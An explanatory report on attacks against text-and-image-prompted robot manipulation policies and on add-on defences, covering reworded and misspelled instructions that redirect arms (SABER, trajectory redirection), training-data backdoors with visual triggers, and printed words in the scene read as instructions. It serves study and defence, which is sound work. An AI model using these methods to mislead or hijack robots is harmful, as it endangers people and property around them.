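# Attacks on robot policies that take text and image prompts, and defences that need no retraining

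## What are these robot policies, and where can they be attacked?

A robot manipulation policy is a trained model that turns a request and the robot's current sensor readings into movements of an arm and gripper. A conventional factory robot runs a program written for one job. Newer policies take the job from a prompt of text, images or both, so one model can attempt many tasks, including some it wasn't trained on. Researchers train most of these policies by imitation. The model is given camera images and an instruction from a recorded demonstration, and learns to predict the action that a human operator or a scripted program took next.

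The same flexibility gives attackers more ways to move the arm. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker may not need to break into a motor controller, because false information that the model relies on can be enough to cause a harmful movement. That information might be a reworded request, a printed pattern on the table, or doctored recordings in the training set.

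Following one task from beginning to end helps show where each of these gets in. A user gives the prompt "put the object in this picture into the bowl" and attaches a picture of a red block. The table holds the block, a bowl and a few unrelated objects.

### VIMA: a separate encoder for the prompt

Jiang, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *VIMA*, built an early policy for prompts that mix text and images. A tokeniser first splits the prompt's words into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that the network can process. A small image network turns the picture of the block into a vector too. These vectors, in the prompt's original order, then pass through the encoder of T5, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. The encoder outputs one vector per token or picture, each now influenced by its neighbours, so the vector for the block's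 picture can also encode that the block is the thing to move. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned only the last two layers of T5 and froze the rest, so that training on robot data would not erase what the model had learned from text.

The controller then brings in the scene. Two cameras, one in front and one overhead, photograph the table, and an object detector cuts the photographs into single objects, typically three to eight per step. Each object becomes a vector that encodes its appearance and position. Together with the robot's earlier actions and a marker for the tool on the arm (a suction cup or a spatula), these vectors form the history. The controller consults the encoded prompt through cross-attention, an operation that compares every history vector with every prompt vector and mixes in the prompt vectors that match best:

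update to the history = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network computes Q (the queries) from the history, and K and V (the keys and values) from the encoded prompt. The number d is the length of the vectors, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. In the example, the vector for the red block on the table should match the picture in the prompt and so pick up the information that the block is the object to lift. Layers of cross-attention alternate with layers of self-attention, in which the history vectors exchange information with each other.

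Finally, a decoder turns the controller's last vector into two poses of the arm, one for picking up and one for putting down. Each pose is set by six small output networks, each of which chooses from a fixed set of bins. Two of the networks set the position on the table and four set the rotation. The table is half a metre by one metre, divided into 50 bins along the short side and 100 along the long side, so each bin is about a centimetre wide. A built-in pick-and-place routine moves the arm between the two poses.

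As a composition of functions, the whole policy is

action = D_a(D_c(E(p), h))

where p is the prompt, E the prompt encoder (T5 and the networks that feed it), h the history up to and including the current camera images, D_c the controller, D_a the action decoder, and the action is the pair of poses. Camera images never pass through E; they reach the controller directly, inside h. The action decoder receives only the controller's output, so a disturbance in the prompt can reach the arm only by changing E(p) and then surviving D_c. Nothing in the wiring itself prevents that.

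Jiang and colleagues also released a simulated test suite, VIMA-Bench, with 17 task templates that range from putting an object into a container to copying a motion shown in video frames. Testing gets harder over four levels: new placements of objects, new combinations of familiar objects and textures, new objects, and new tasks. Runs get no partial credit. The largest version of VIMA completed 81.5% of runs at the first level and 48.6% at the fourth.

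### Vision-language-action models: a shared backbone

Most later policies have no separate prompt encoder. A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually starts from a vision-language model (VLM), a network pretrained on images and text, which its builders then extend to output actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, divide it into a visual encoder, a language backbone and an action decoder, or action head. According to Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026), the visual encoder turns each camera image into a few hundred vectors, one per patch of the image. The tokenised instruction joins them in a single sequence, and the backbone, typically with two to seven billion parameters in open models, processes everything together. In the notation used for VIMA,

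action = D_a(B(p, o))

with B the shared backbone and o the current observation. Words and camera patches mix inside the same layers, so there is generally no encoding of the prompt alone for the later parts to consult.

Most VLAs could not accept the example prompt because they take instructions only as text, so the user would have to write "put the red block into the bowl". Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Interleave-VLA*, removed this restriction by converting 210,000 recorded robot episodes to use instructions of the form "Place [image1] into [image2]" and training existing VLAs on such data. One of these, π0, needed a different input pipeline but no change to its architecture. *Unveiling the Potential of Vision-Language-Action Models with Open-Ended Multimodal Instructions* (2025) describes another such model, in which one vision encoder handles both the pictures in the instruction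 and the camera views. A picture of the block therefore goes through the same encoder whether it is attached to the prompt or lying on the table in view of the camera, and only its place in the input sequence differs.

Action heads come in three main kinds. The first outputs tokens, as a language model does when it writes words. *OpenVLA* (2024) divides each dimension of the movement into 256 bins and represents each bin with one of the 256 rarest tokens in the language model's vocabulary. According to *SCALE* (2026), OpenVLA outputs seven of these tokens per control step: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. For the red block, the model would output a long series of these seven-token commands, each moving the gripper slightly.

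A second kind of head computes the values directly, in one pass. This is fast, but a single answer cannot represent two equally good options, such as the gripper approaching the block from the left or from the right.

The third kind uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and corrects it in a few small steps until it forms a usable movement. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) attached a flow-matching head, which they call an action expert, to a VLM with three billion parameters. The model takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and outputs 50 future actions at once, a sequence called an action chunk. *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) uses π0's successor, π0.5, which still pairs a three-billion-parameter backbone with a smaller action expert, and sets the chunk length to 32 actions.

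VLAs also differ in how the action expert gets its information. In π0, the expert and the backbone share an attention operation in every layer. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 has a separate action network that receives the backbone's features through cross-attention, much as VIMA's controller receives the prompt, except that GR00T's features already combine the prompt and the camera view.

### Prompt, observation and the ways in

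The prompt tells the robot what to do, and the observation consists of the camera images and joint or gripper state that the robot senses while doing it. The prompt normally stays fixed for the whole task, while the observation changes at every step. Li, Yin and colleagues keep the instruction separate from the observation, whereas Black and colleagues count the language command as part of it. The choice makes little practical difference when training a policy, but it matters a good deal for security because only the user has the authority to set the task. If a label on a bowl reads "throw the block on the floor", that text is part of the scene, and a robot that obeys it has mistaken an observation for a prompt.

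An attacker can get at a policy in six places.

| Entry point | In the example | What the attacker needs | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction text | "put … into the bowl" | a way to write or alter the request | VIMA: prompt encoder. VLA: backbone |
| Prompt images | the picture of the block | a way to supply or alter the picture | VIMA: prompt encoder. VLA: vision encoder, in models that accept pictures |
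| Camera view | the table as the cameras show it | access to the scene or the image feed | VIMA: object detector, then controller. VLA: vision encoder |
| Robot state | joint angles, gripper position | access to the sensors or the software that reports them | VIMA: controller (tool marker only). VLA: backbone or action head |
| Training data | recorded demonstrations | a place in the data supply before training | the policy's weights |
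| Pretrained ancestor | T5, or the VLM under a VLA | influence over the published model, or simply a copy of it | the inherited weights |

The last row covers two threats. An attacker may tamper with a public model before a robotics team builds on it or, with much less effort, download the unmodified model and study it. Li, Yin and colleagues note that robot training usually leaves the vision encoder frozen or only lightly changed, so an attacker can learn a lot about a policy with secret weights by studying the public model it was built on.

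Many attacks touch several of these places, so Liu and colleagues classify each one by the first boundary the attacker crosses. For example, doctored demonstrations might teach a policy to drop the block whenever a blue mug is in view. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, and it counts as an attack on the training data even though the trigger arrives through the camera.

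Researchers have studied some points of attack much more than others. Liu and colleagues collected 58 attack studies up to August 2026, covering a wider class of robots that includes those with a language model as planner. Half of the studies involved cameras and other sensors, 16 the supply of data and models, 15 the user's instruction, and four the robot's state or its internal map of the world. Their scheme has no separate category for pictures in the prompt, probably because few policies accept them. Liu and colleagues warn against treating these counts of papers as a measure of risk.

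### Why acting in a loop matters

An image classifier gives one answer and stops. A robot policy acts, looks at the result and acts again, and each action changes what the cameras show next. If the chance of an error at each step is ε, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With a 1% error chance and 100 steps this comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

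In real tasks, errors at different steps are not independent. A policy that misses the block gets a new camera image and can try again, so one error need not ruin the task. But an error can also move the arm into a position that no demonstration covered, where further errors are more likely. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes error compounding to the policy's inability to recover, and proves that, without further assumptions, the worst-case loss relative to the demonstrator grows with the square of the number of steps for any learning algorithm. The standard bound, given in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), is proportional to R × H × L, where R is the largest total reward, H is the number of steps and L is the error rate on situations from the demonstrations. This bound grows with the square of H when every step earns a reward, because R then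 grows with H. For a task that simply succeeds or fails, R is one, so the bound grows only in proportion to H.

Action chunks reduce the number of decisions. The policy in *RoboQuest* (2026) predicts 20 actions at a time, enough for one second of movement, and then uses a new image to predict the next 20. One hundred control steps therefore require only five decisions. If each decision still had a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would fall to about 5%. The real gain is presumably smaller, because a decision about a whole second of movement is harder than one about a twentieth of a second. Chunks also delay corrections, since the arm follows a bad chunk for a full second before the policy can respond to a new image.

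This arithmetic doesn't describe attacks very well. Random errors push the arm in different directions and may partly cancel, but an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to disturb the model, can stay in view for the entire task and push the arm the same way at every step. Liu and colleagues therefore consider the size of a pixel change a poor guide to the danger, and recommend measuring how far the trajectory strays and the scene's final state.

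### Measuring an attack

How alarming an attack is depends first on what the attacker needed. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients and can calculate which change to the input will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only supply inputs and observe what happens. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. An attacker may also compute an attack on one model and use it on another, which is called transfer. An attack's label can understate the access it needs. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) notes that the patch attack EDPA, which its inventors call model-agnostic, still requires access to the encoder's internal representations. Separately from access to the model, some attacks require physical access, for instance to put a patch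 on the table.

An untargeted attack tries to make the robot fail in any way, while a targeted attack, which is generally harder, tries to cause a particular outcome, such as the block ending up in the bin. The same survey describes an evaluation in simulation and on real robots in which most existing attacks on VLAs only caused untargeted failures or froze the arm.

The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. The attack success rate is the share of trials that an attack spoils, and it depends heavily on which trials one counts. Suppose that an attack ruins exactly one in five of the tasks that a policy would otherwise complete, and that tasks which fail without the attack also fail with it:

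| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without attack | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Tasks completed under attack | 76 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| Attack success rate, all tasks counted | 24% | 52% |
| Attack success rate, clean failures excluded | 20% | 20% |

Policy B looks more than twice as vulnerable on the first count only because it fails more often without an attack. Counted that way, an attack that had no effect on VIMA would score 18.5% at the first level of VIMA-Bench and 51.4% at the fourth. Liu and colleagues recommend testing every family of attacks on the same set of tasks, the ones the policy completes without interference. Results on these tasks still vary somewhat by chance, because flow matching starts from random numbers. A policy that completes a task four times out of five may pass one clean run and fail the next. Repeating the clean runs shows how much of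 the apparent effect is chance.

Targeted attacks should be measured more strictly, by the share of trials that end in the state the attacker wanted. If the attacker wanted the block in the bin, a trial in which the robot knocks over the bowl doesn't count as a success, even though the robot failed its user.

Much of the research on VLAs uses LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark with four main suites of tasks. The Spatial suite varies the arrangement of objects, Object varies the objects, Goal varies what the robot has to do, and the Long suite combines several steps in each task. In LIBERO the policy receives text instructions and outputs a stream of small arm movements, while in VIMA-Bench it receives text mixed with pictures and outputs whole pick-and-place moves. An attack's success rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on the other, and researchers have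 much less experience with picture prompts.

### Three degrees of add-on defence

Retraining a policy on attacked examples may make it more robust, but the owner of a finished policy often lacks the data, the computing power or the right to do so. An add-on defence protects the policy without retraining. These defences fall into three groups, according to how much access they need to the policy's internals.

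A wrapper works outside the policy. It may rewrite the instruction before the policy receives it, blank out part of a camera image, or check an action before the motors carry it out. Liu and colleagues list several examples, including BYOVLA, which removes distractions from the camera image at run time, and VLSA, which adds a layer of safety constraints to the output. A wrapper needs access only to inputs and outputs, so it can protect even a policy that its owner uses through a remote service. However, it can be slow. If a policy replans once a second, the policy and wrapper must together finish computing within that second to keep the arm moving.

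The next degree changes internal activations, the vectors that pass between layers while the policy runs. In the example, a defence might detect that the controller's vectors have moved towards a pattern typical of attacks and shift them back. Liu and colleagues cite CEE, which steers the hidden states of language models that control robots, and SAFE-Dict, which intervenes on concepts it finds in the activations. These defences can act before the policy produces an unsafe movement. They require access to the running model, and it is uncertain whether a direction that represents "danger" in one model also does so in another.

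The deepest degree is a ready-made weight update. The owner replaces the policy's weights θ with θ + Δ, where Δ is a correction somebody has already computed, perhaps on a related model. Installing the update only requires addition, so the protected policy needs no new training. θ and Δ must have the same shape, and the further fine-tuning has moved the policy from the model that produced Δ, the less reason there is to expect the correction to work as it did on that model.

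A fair test of any of these defences measures the success rate on clean tasks and the added delay as well as the attack success rate, because a robot that refuses every request has an attack success rate close to zero but is useless. The test should also include an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, because an attacker who knows that a wrapper blanks out suspicious patches will look for a patch that does not appear suspicious.

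## What happens when the wording of the instruction changes?

Changing three or four characters in an instruction can make a current policy carry an object to the wrong place. Yet some of the same policies complete more than half of their tasks when researchers delete the instruction altogether. Most of this apparent conflict arises because the objects on the table already determine the task in many test scenes, so the policy does not need the instruction.

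### VIMA with damaged and reworded prompts

In an early test, Jiang and colleagues ran VIMA on prompts with words either swapped or randomly masked, and its success rate fell only slightly. They attribute this robustness to VIMA's pretrained T5 encoder.

Swapping words in a prompt can change what it asks for. If a policy completes the original task anyway, it may be robust to the change, but it is equally plausible that it did not use the words. When a prompt has the form "put [picture] into [picture]", the pictures identify both objects and the remaining words add little.

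In *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*, Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) gave VIMA a harder test by having a language model reword the prompts of four VIMA-Bench tasks in four ways: a plain paraphrase, a very long paraphrase, a version with synonyms for the adjectives, and a version with synonyms for the nouns. They ran each version in 150 scenarios per task. They also tried a rule for selecting rewordings that badly disrupted the robot while staying close to the original prompt.

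| Task | Original prompt | Four kinds of rewording | Rewording picked by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object into a container | 98.7% | 66.0–76.7% | 50.0% |
| Move objects that have a given texture | 100% | 90.7–100% | 87.3% |
| Sweep a set number of objects without crossing a line | 94.7% | 88.7–90.0% | 86.0% |
| Put an object into several containers in order, then return it | 48.0% | 8.7–16.0% | 0.7% |

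The four kinds of rewording lowered performance by 19.4 percentage points on average, with most of the loss on the first and last tasks. These tests used the easiest level of VIMA-Bench, where every original prompt also appears word for word in the training data, so any rewording was new to the model. With unfamiliar objects, the average loss on the first task grew from about 30 points to about 46.

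The failures are partly due to the rewordings, some of which changed the meaning of the instruction. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge whether each new prompt still carried the same information as the original. On the first task, plain paraphrases scored 0.79 out of 1, while versions with new adjectives scored only 0.13. One published example adds a swirling pattern to the description of the container, so a person following that prompt might also have looked for a different container.

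Wu and colleagues also altered the camera images in nine ways, which lowered performance by an average of 29.1 points. Rotating the image by at most two degrees, cropping 2% off the border and warping it by a similar amount each lowered performance by 67 to 69 points. The other six changes lowered it by about 10 points on average, and one of these was heavy noise that made the image very different from the original by a standard similarity measure.

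Misplaced objects alone can't explain the collapse under rotation. On a table one metre long, rotating the image two degrees about its centre moves even an object at the far end by less than two centimetres. Shifting the whole image by 5%, or about five centimetres, caused a drop of only 11 points. One possible cause of the collapse is the segmentation map that VIMA received along with the colour image. Each pixel's value in this map is the number of an object. Rotating, cropping and warping all resample an image, and resampling such a map can create wrong object numbers. A single false object in the map caused a drop of 24 points, compared with 5 for a white rectangle in the colour image. If this explanation is right, the 29.1 points depend a good deal on an input format that most newer policies don't use.

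In a small trial of a defence in the same paper, Wu and colleagues showed a GPT-based agent 30 examples of original prompts with their reworded versions, then had it restore the original prompt before VIMA received it. On the first task, VIMA completed 86% to 92% of runs with reworded prompts when the agent was used, compared with 66% to 77% without the agent in the main experiment and 98% without an attack. Wu and colleagues report the remaining loss as 7.0%, although the four results with the agent average nine percentage points below the 98% result.

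This gain is useful because it requires no changes to VIMA, but the test conditions were favourable. Wu and colleagues tested the agent on one task, with one sentence pattern and 50 scenarios, and its examples came from the same four kinds of rewording that it then had to undo. An attacker who knew about the agent could use a different kind of rewording.

### Deliberate attacks on current models

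Wu and colleagues used ordinary rewordings and did not search for the most damaging text. Later attackers did search for it, using optimised prefixes against VIMA and subtler edits against newer vision-language-action models.

In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to edit instructions so that a robot fails. This black-box attacker learns only from what the simulated robot does after each edit. It can replace, add or remove words, introduce typing errors, or insert a clause. It can use its editing tools up to four times and change up to 200 characters, but the version trained to cause failure changed only 13 on average.

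Wu, Shi and colleagues trained the attacker against π0.5 on seven of the ten tasks in each LIBERO suite. They then tested it on the other three, against π0.5 and five models it had never practised on. Average success over the six models fell from 93.9% to 73.3%. The loss was very uneven:

| LIBERO suite | Success without attack | Success under attack | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6% | 86.7% | 8.9 |
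| Object | 97.8% | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| Goal | 100% | 51.1% | 48.9 |
| Long | 82.2% | 66.7% | 15.5 |

Two more attackers, trained to cause other kinds of harm, made the robot's action sequences 55% longer and increased constraint violations, such as collisions and excessive force, by 33%.

Each model's result on each suite comes from 15 episodes, so a single episode changes it by 6.7 points. On the Spatial suite, π0.5 lost exactly one episode. On the Goal suite, the six models together lost 44 of 90 episodes to the attack, which is far too many to be chance. The whole study took place in simulation and changed only text.

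Training penalises the attacker for the number of characters it changes and the number of tools it uses, but not for changing the instruction's meaning. If the attacker replaces the name of an object, a policy that obeys the new instruction fails the original task, and the score records this as a successful attack. Some of the drop in task success on the Goal suite may therefore come from the policy obeying the changed instruction. GPT-5 mini was nearly as effective as the trained attacker without any training for the purpose. With the same tools, it reduced task success by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 for the trained attacker, but it used more than twice as many character edits.

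SABER's attacker succeeds if the robot fails in any way. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who wants a particular wrong outcome. In the main example, the user asks the robot to put a bowl on the stove, and the robot puts it on a plate. The attacker may change only the instruction, once, before the episode starts. The altered text must stay close to the original in spelling and still be readable as the original command. It may not mention the plate or contain any language that overrides the request.

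To get target actions, the attacker first openly instructs the policy to put the bowl on the plate and records what it does. The search then looks for a slightly misspelled version of the stove instruction that leads to similar actions. Testing candidates on stored images isn't enough, because the robot's actions change the images it receives next. The search therefore runs the most promising candidates from start to finish, collects the resulting images, and scores new candidates on those as well.

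Puthumanaillam and colleagues also derive a bound that shows when this can work. Take a reference controller that reaches the attacker's goal. Let ε_k be the difference between its action and the attacked policy's action at decision k, both computed for the state that the attacked policy has actually reached. After K decisions, the distance δ_K between the attacked run and the reference run satisfies

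δ_K ≤ L · Σ αᴷ⁻¹⁻ᵏ · ε_k, summed over k from 0 to K − 1

Here L measures how strongly an action changes the state, and α measures how much an existing gap grows from one decision to the next. With α = 1.1 and 20 decisions, a mismatch at the first decision counts about six times as much as one at the last. An attacker who gets the opening movements right can therefore tolerate some errors later. The bound assumes that small differences in action have proportionately small effects, which is doubtful when the robot grasps the bowl, because the gripper either holds it or doesn't.

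The simulation results include only episodes in which the policy could complete both the original task and the attacker's task when asked openly. An attack counted as successful only if the original task failed and the object ended up where the attacker wanted it. The attack succeeded in 82.8% to 97.5% of these episodes, depending on the model, and in more than 90% for seven of the nine models. π0.5 was the most vulnerable. The typical edit was between two and six characters. The team also ran the attack on a real arm with three models, searching for the prompts on the robot itself, and success on the original tasks collapsed.

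A further experiment on π0.5 traced the effect to the misspelled destination word, which splits into unusual tokens. When the team replaced the model's internal vectors for those tokens with the vectors from the correctly spelled word, the first actions no longer resembled the attacker's task. Replacing the vectors for other words in the command had little effect.

Even without gradients, the attacker needs enough access to query the same policy with many different texts and watch it act in the same scene. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate what an attacker could do against a locked-down robot. In simulation, they also optimised each prompt for one fixed starting state and judged it on a single run, with a fixed random seed for the models whose actions depend on noise. The high rates therefore show that a harmful misspelling almost always exists for a given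 episode, but not that the same misspelling would still work if the objects started in different positions.

Cleaning the text before it reaches the policy makes attacks less successful, but how much depends on the method. For π0.5 on the Goal suite, the attack succeeded 95.1% of the time with no cleaning. Tidying the spaces lowered this to 83.7%, and spelling correction lowered it to 31.8%. Replacing each instruction with the nearest one on a list of approved tasks lowered it to 7.4% and kept 94.2% of the policy's success without an attack. Such a list suits a robot with a fixed set of jobs, but it rules out the open-ended instructions that are the main reason for using a VLA.

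### When the scene already determines the task

Other researchers made much larger changes to the wording and often saw much smaller effects. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, including new camera positions, lighting and instructions. They had language models rewrite the instructions in longer and chattier forms, replace object names with everyday descriptions, or alter the reasoning the instruction required. Rewriting lowered scores by 25.3 points on average, compared with about 62 for moving the camera. The original OpenVLA lost 49.7 points, while its successor OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous actions in chunks, lost 15.6.

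Fei and colleagues describe the models as largely insensitive to language, which understates a 25-point loss. The results for OpenVLA-OFT still needed explaining. The model could not simply have been matching keywords, since some of the rewritten instructions left out the usual ones. Fei and colleagues therefore gave it an empty instruction, and its success on the Object suite hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup it was trained to pick up, success fell almost to zero and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

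This behaviour is a visual shortcut, in which the policy chooses the task from the look of the scene. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured it by removing the instruction from three models in all four LIBERO suites. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of tasks on average, and π0.5 completed 51.7%. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) also ran π0.5 with an empty prompt. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model without any instructions.

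| Policy, with no instruction at test time | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (Fang and colleagues) | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0.5 (Fang and colleagues) | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π0.5 (Grant and colleagues) | 62.0% | 22.0% | 6.0% | 56.6% |
| π0 (Fang and colleagues) | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| Model trained without instructions (Lian and colleagues) | 90.2% | 99.6% | 9.8% | 86.0% |

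The results in the Goal column arise because all ten tasks in that suite share the same scene, so the camera image doesn't show which one the user wants. A policy that chose one of the ten without using the instruction and executed it perfectly would score 10%. In the other three suites, each scene generally goes with one task, so a policy that recognises the scene can choose the right task without the instruction.

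Lian and colleagues put this in terms of information. Let v be the camera image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left-hand side is the information that the instruction and the action share beyond what the image already explains. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If every scene has one task, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is too, and imitation training gives the model no reason to learn what the words mean. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a model that ignores the instruction fails nine times out of ten.

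The problem also occurs outside LIBERO. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, Lian and colleagues found that a model trained without language completed 44.6%, and the same model trained with language completed 47.8%. People usually collect robot data by repeating one task many times in one setting, so scene and task are often strongly linked.

However, scores with an empty instruction are hard to interpret, because an empty prompt is itself an unfamiliar input and may make a policy fail even when the scene contains all the information it needs. The model trained without instructions completed 99.6% of the Object suite from the image alone, yet π0.5 scored 56.6% there in one study and 22.0% in the other when the instruction was empty. π0.5 evidently relies to some extent on having an instruction, whether or not it uses the meaning. The studies also disagree about where language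 matters. Fei and colleagues reported a marked loss for OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long suite, but Fang and colleagues found that it completed 85.0% of that suite. The other three studies all found a collapse on Goal, which is also easier to explain than a loss on Long.

A better test still gives the robot an instruction, but for a different task. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark for this, LIBERO-CF, with 50 tasks that are possible in familiar LIBERO scenes but differ from the ones demonstrated there. With π0.5, the gripper touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs and the robot completed the requested task in 13.2%, but it completed the demonstrated task instead in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 4.7%, 0.4% and 78.6%.

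The robots had also had less practice at the requested tasks, so some failures may reflect a lack of skill. To check, the team removed the old task's object from the scenes in one suite and repeated the instructions. Average success over three models rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. In many of the earlier failures, then, the robot could apparently do the task but went for the wrong object.

Shortcuts explain SABER's uneven results well, because altered text can only affect a policy that uses the text. SABER's edits did the most damage in the Goal suite, where the policy needs the instruction, and little in Spatial and Object, where it can mostly do without it.

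The redirection results are harder to reconcile with the other findings. Puthumanaillam and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT completed the attacker's task in 97.2% of cases on the Object suite when the instruction openly asked for it. Fei and colleagues found almost no success when they named a different object in the same kind of scene, and Fang and colleagues found none. The choice of alternative tasks may explain part of this gap, but the gap is very large. The redirection study's clean success rates for π0.5 are also identical in all four suites to those Fang and colleagues list for the older π0. Redirection by a small misspelling is quite plausible on the Goal suite, where the policies were trained on several tasks in one scene. The equally high rates on the other suites need to be replicated independently before anyone relies on them.

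Fang and colleagues also propose a remedy that leaves the policy's weights alone. They compute two actions for each observation, one with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary policy, and a larger ω gives the instruction more influence. The π0.5 experiments used ω = 1.5. Running the same policy twice raised success on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 16.8%. Training a separate model to supply the action without language raised success to 21.7%. The time per action chunk grew from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

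These gains are modest. The formula amplifies whatever difference the instruction makes, so it would presumably also amplify the difference made by an attacker's edit. Making a policy follow instructions more closely may therefore make it less resistant to bad ones.

### Do instructions retrieve memorised movements?

Grant and colleagues offer a more radical account, in which a fine-tuned policy stores a movement for each training task, tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The scene and instruction together select a movement, which the policy replays largely regardless of where the objects are now. In their opening example, a policy reliably puts a can of soup into a basket, but puts it on the floor after somebody moves the basket five centimetres to the left.

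One study's main experiment records a policy's internal activations while it performs one task, then writes them into the policy when it is given a different scene and instruction. If the activations encoded something like "pick up the soup", the robot might look for the soup in the new scene. Instead, π0.5 followed the path from the old scene in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In tests on a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 runs, the arm failed to adjust and closed its gripper on another block or on nothing.

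This result is striking, but it is limited evidence about instructions. Grant and colleagues overwrote the activations in two late layers of the action expert at every step. Those activations may already encode the movement itself, in which case copying them would copy the movement regardless of how the policy had chosen it. The experiment does show that the last part of π0.5 fails to correct a movement that doesn't suit the scene. The effect was much weaker in two other models, with rates of 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA.

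A second experiment tested the role of language more directly. The team copied backbone activations from a run with the correct instruction into a run with an empty one, and success on the Goal suite rose from 6% to 80%. Information about which task to do evidently passes through the backbone. This would be true whether the policy understood its instruction or only used it as a label for a stored movement.

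Behavioural tests give the retrieval account some support. Fei and colleagues found that several models coped well with extra objects on the table but succeeded much less often when the target object itself was moved, as expected if they had learned positions. In LIBERO-CF, models that failed usually performed the old task completely and competently. Retrieval would also explain how a small misspelling can produce a coherent wrong outcome, since the damaged word would only have to select a different stored movement. Puthumanaillam and colleagues limited their attacks to tasks that the policy could already perform on request.

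π0 and π0.5 do better than a pure lookup table would. In one LIBERO-CF suite, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of runs, although that object was part of the background in the demonstrations. On a real robot, Fang and colleagues asked π0.5 for two objects that were absent from its fine-tuning data, and it completed 50% of the trials for one and 60% for the other. Its broader pretraining probably helped. Retrieval seems to describe well how a policy behaves in the few scenes it was fine-tuned on, which is what most LIBERO results measure, but it describes less well what the same model can do with less familiar objects.

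### Telling robustness from deafness

A policy that is robust to wording does the same thing when two instructions mean the same, and different things when they mean different things. Rewording tests check only the first half, and a policy that ignores language passes them easily. Putting the results of Fei and colleagues beside those of Fang and colleagues shows how misleading this can be:

| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
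|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Rewritten instruction, same task | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| No instruction | 69.1% | 18.5% |
| Instruction for a new task: touches the right object | 4.7% | 28.8% |
| Instruction for a new task: completes it | 0.4% | 9.6% |
| Instruction for a new task: completes the old task | 78.6% | 45.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT is 20 points more robust than π0 to rewritten instructions, but the last three rows show that it mostly ignores the instruction. π0's actions depend more on what the instruction asks for.

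Testers can therefore tell the two apart by giving the policy an instruction for a different, feasible task without changing the scene. This test works best when the policy has already learned several tasks in that scene, as in LIBERO's Goal suite, because missing skill then can't explain a failure to switch. Testers should count separately how often the robot does the new task, the old one and neither. They should also run the policy with an empty instruction to learn how much it can do from the scene alone, and have people confirm that the rewordings in the other half of the test preserve the meaning.

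Attack results need the same check. SABER lowered the six models' scores by only 8.9 points on the Object suite, but that shows resistance to the attack only if the models also switch tasks there when the user asks. A robot that ignores all instructions will be unaffected by an attacker's wording, but it will also ignore its owner's corrections.

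## Can words and pictures in the scene act as instructions?

An attacker who can't change a robot's instruction may still be able to leave printed words where its camera will see them. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, such words misled robots quite often. Nearly all of these experiments used modular systems, in which one model recognises objects or plans the task and separate software moves the robot. There is much less evidence about end-to-end VLAs.

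### Why printed words have an effect

Many robots recognise objects with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images with their captions. One network turns an image into a vector u, the other turns a piece of text into a vector v, and training brings matching pairs close together. To find a cup, the robot compares each object it sees with the word "cup":

score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The image network responds to writing as well as to shapes, so a piece of paper with "cup" written on it can score about as high as a real cup. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, cite a benchmark in which the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by 26 percentage points on average when handwritten labels appeared in the images.

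Models that generate text have a related problem. Like the backbone of a VLA, they process the camera image and the user's prompt together. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, point out that the words on a sign don't show who wrote them. The model may well be able to tell that the words came from the image, but this doesn't help it distinguish a genuine warning from an attacker's sign, since both appear in the image.

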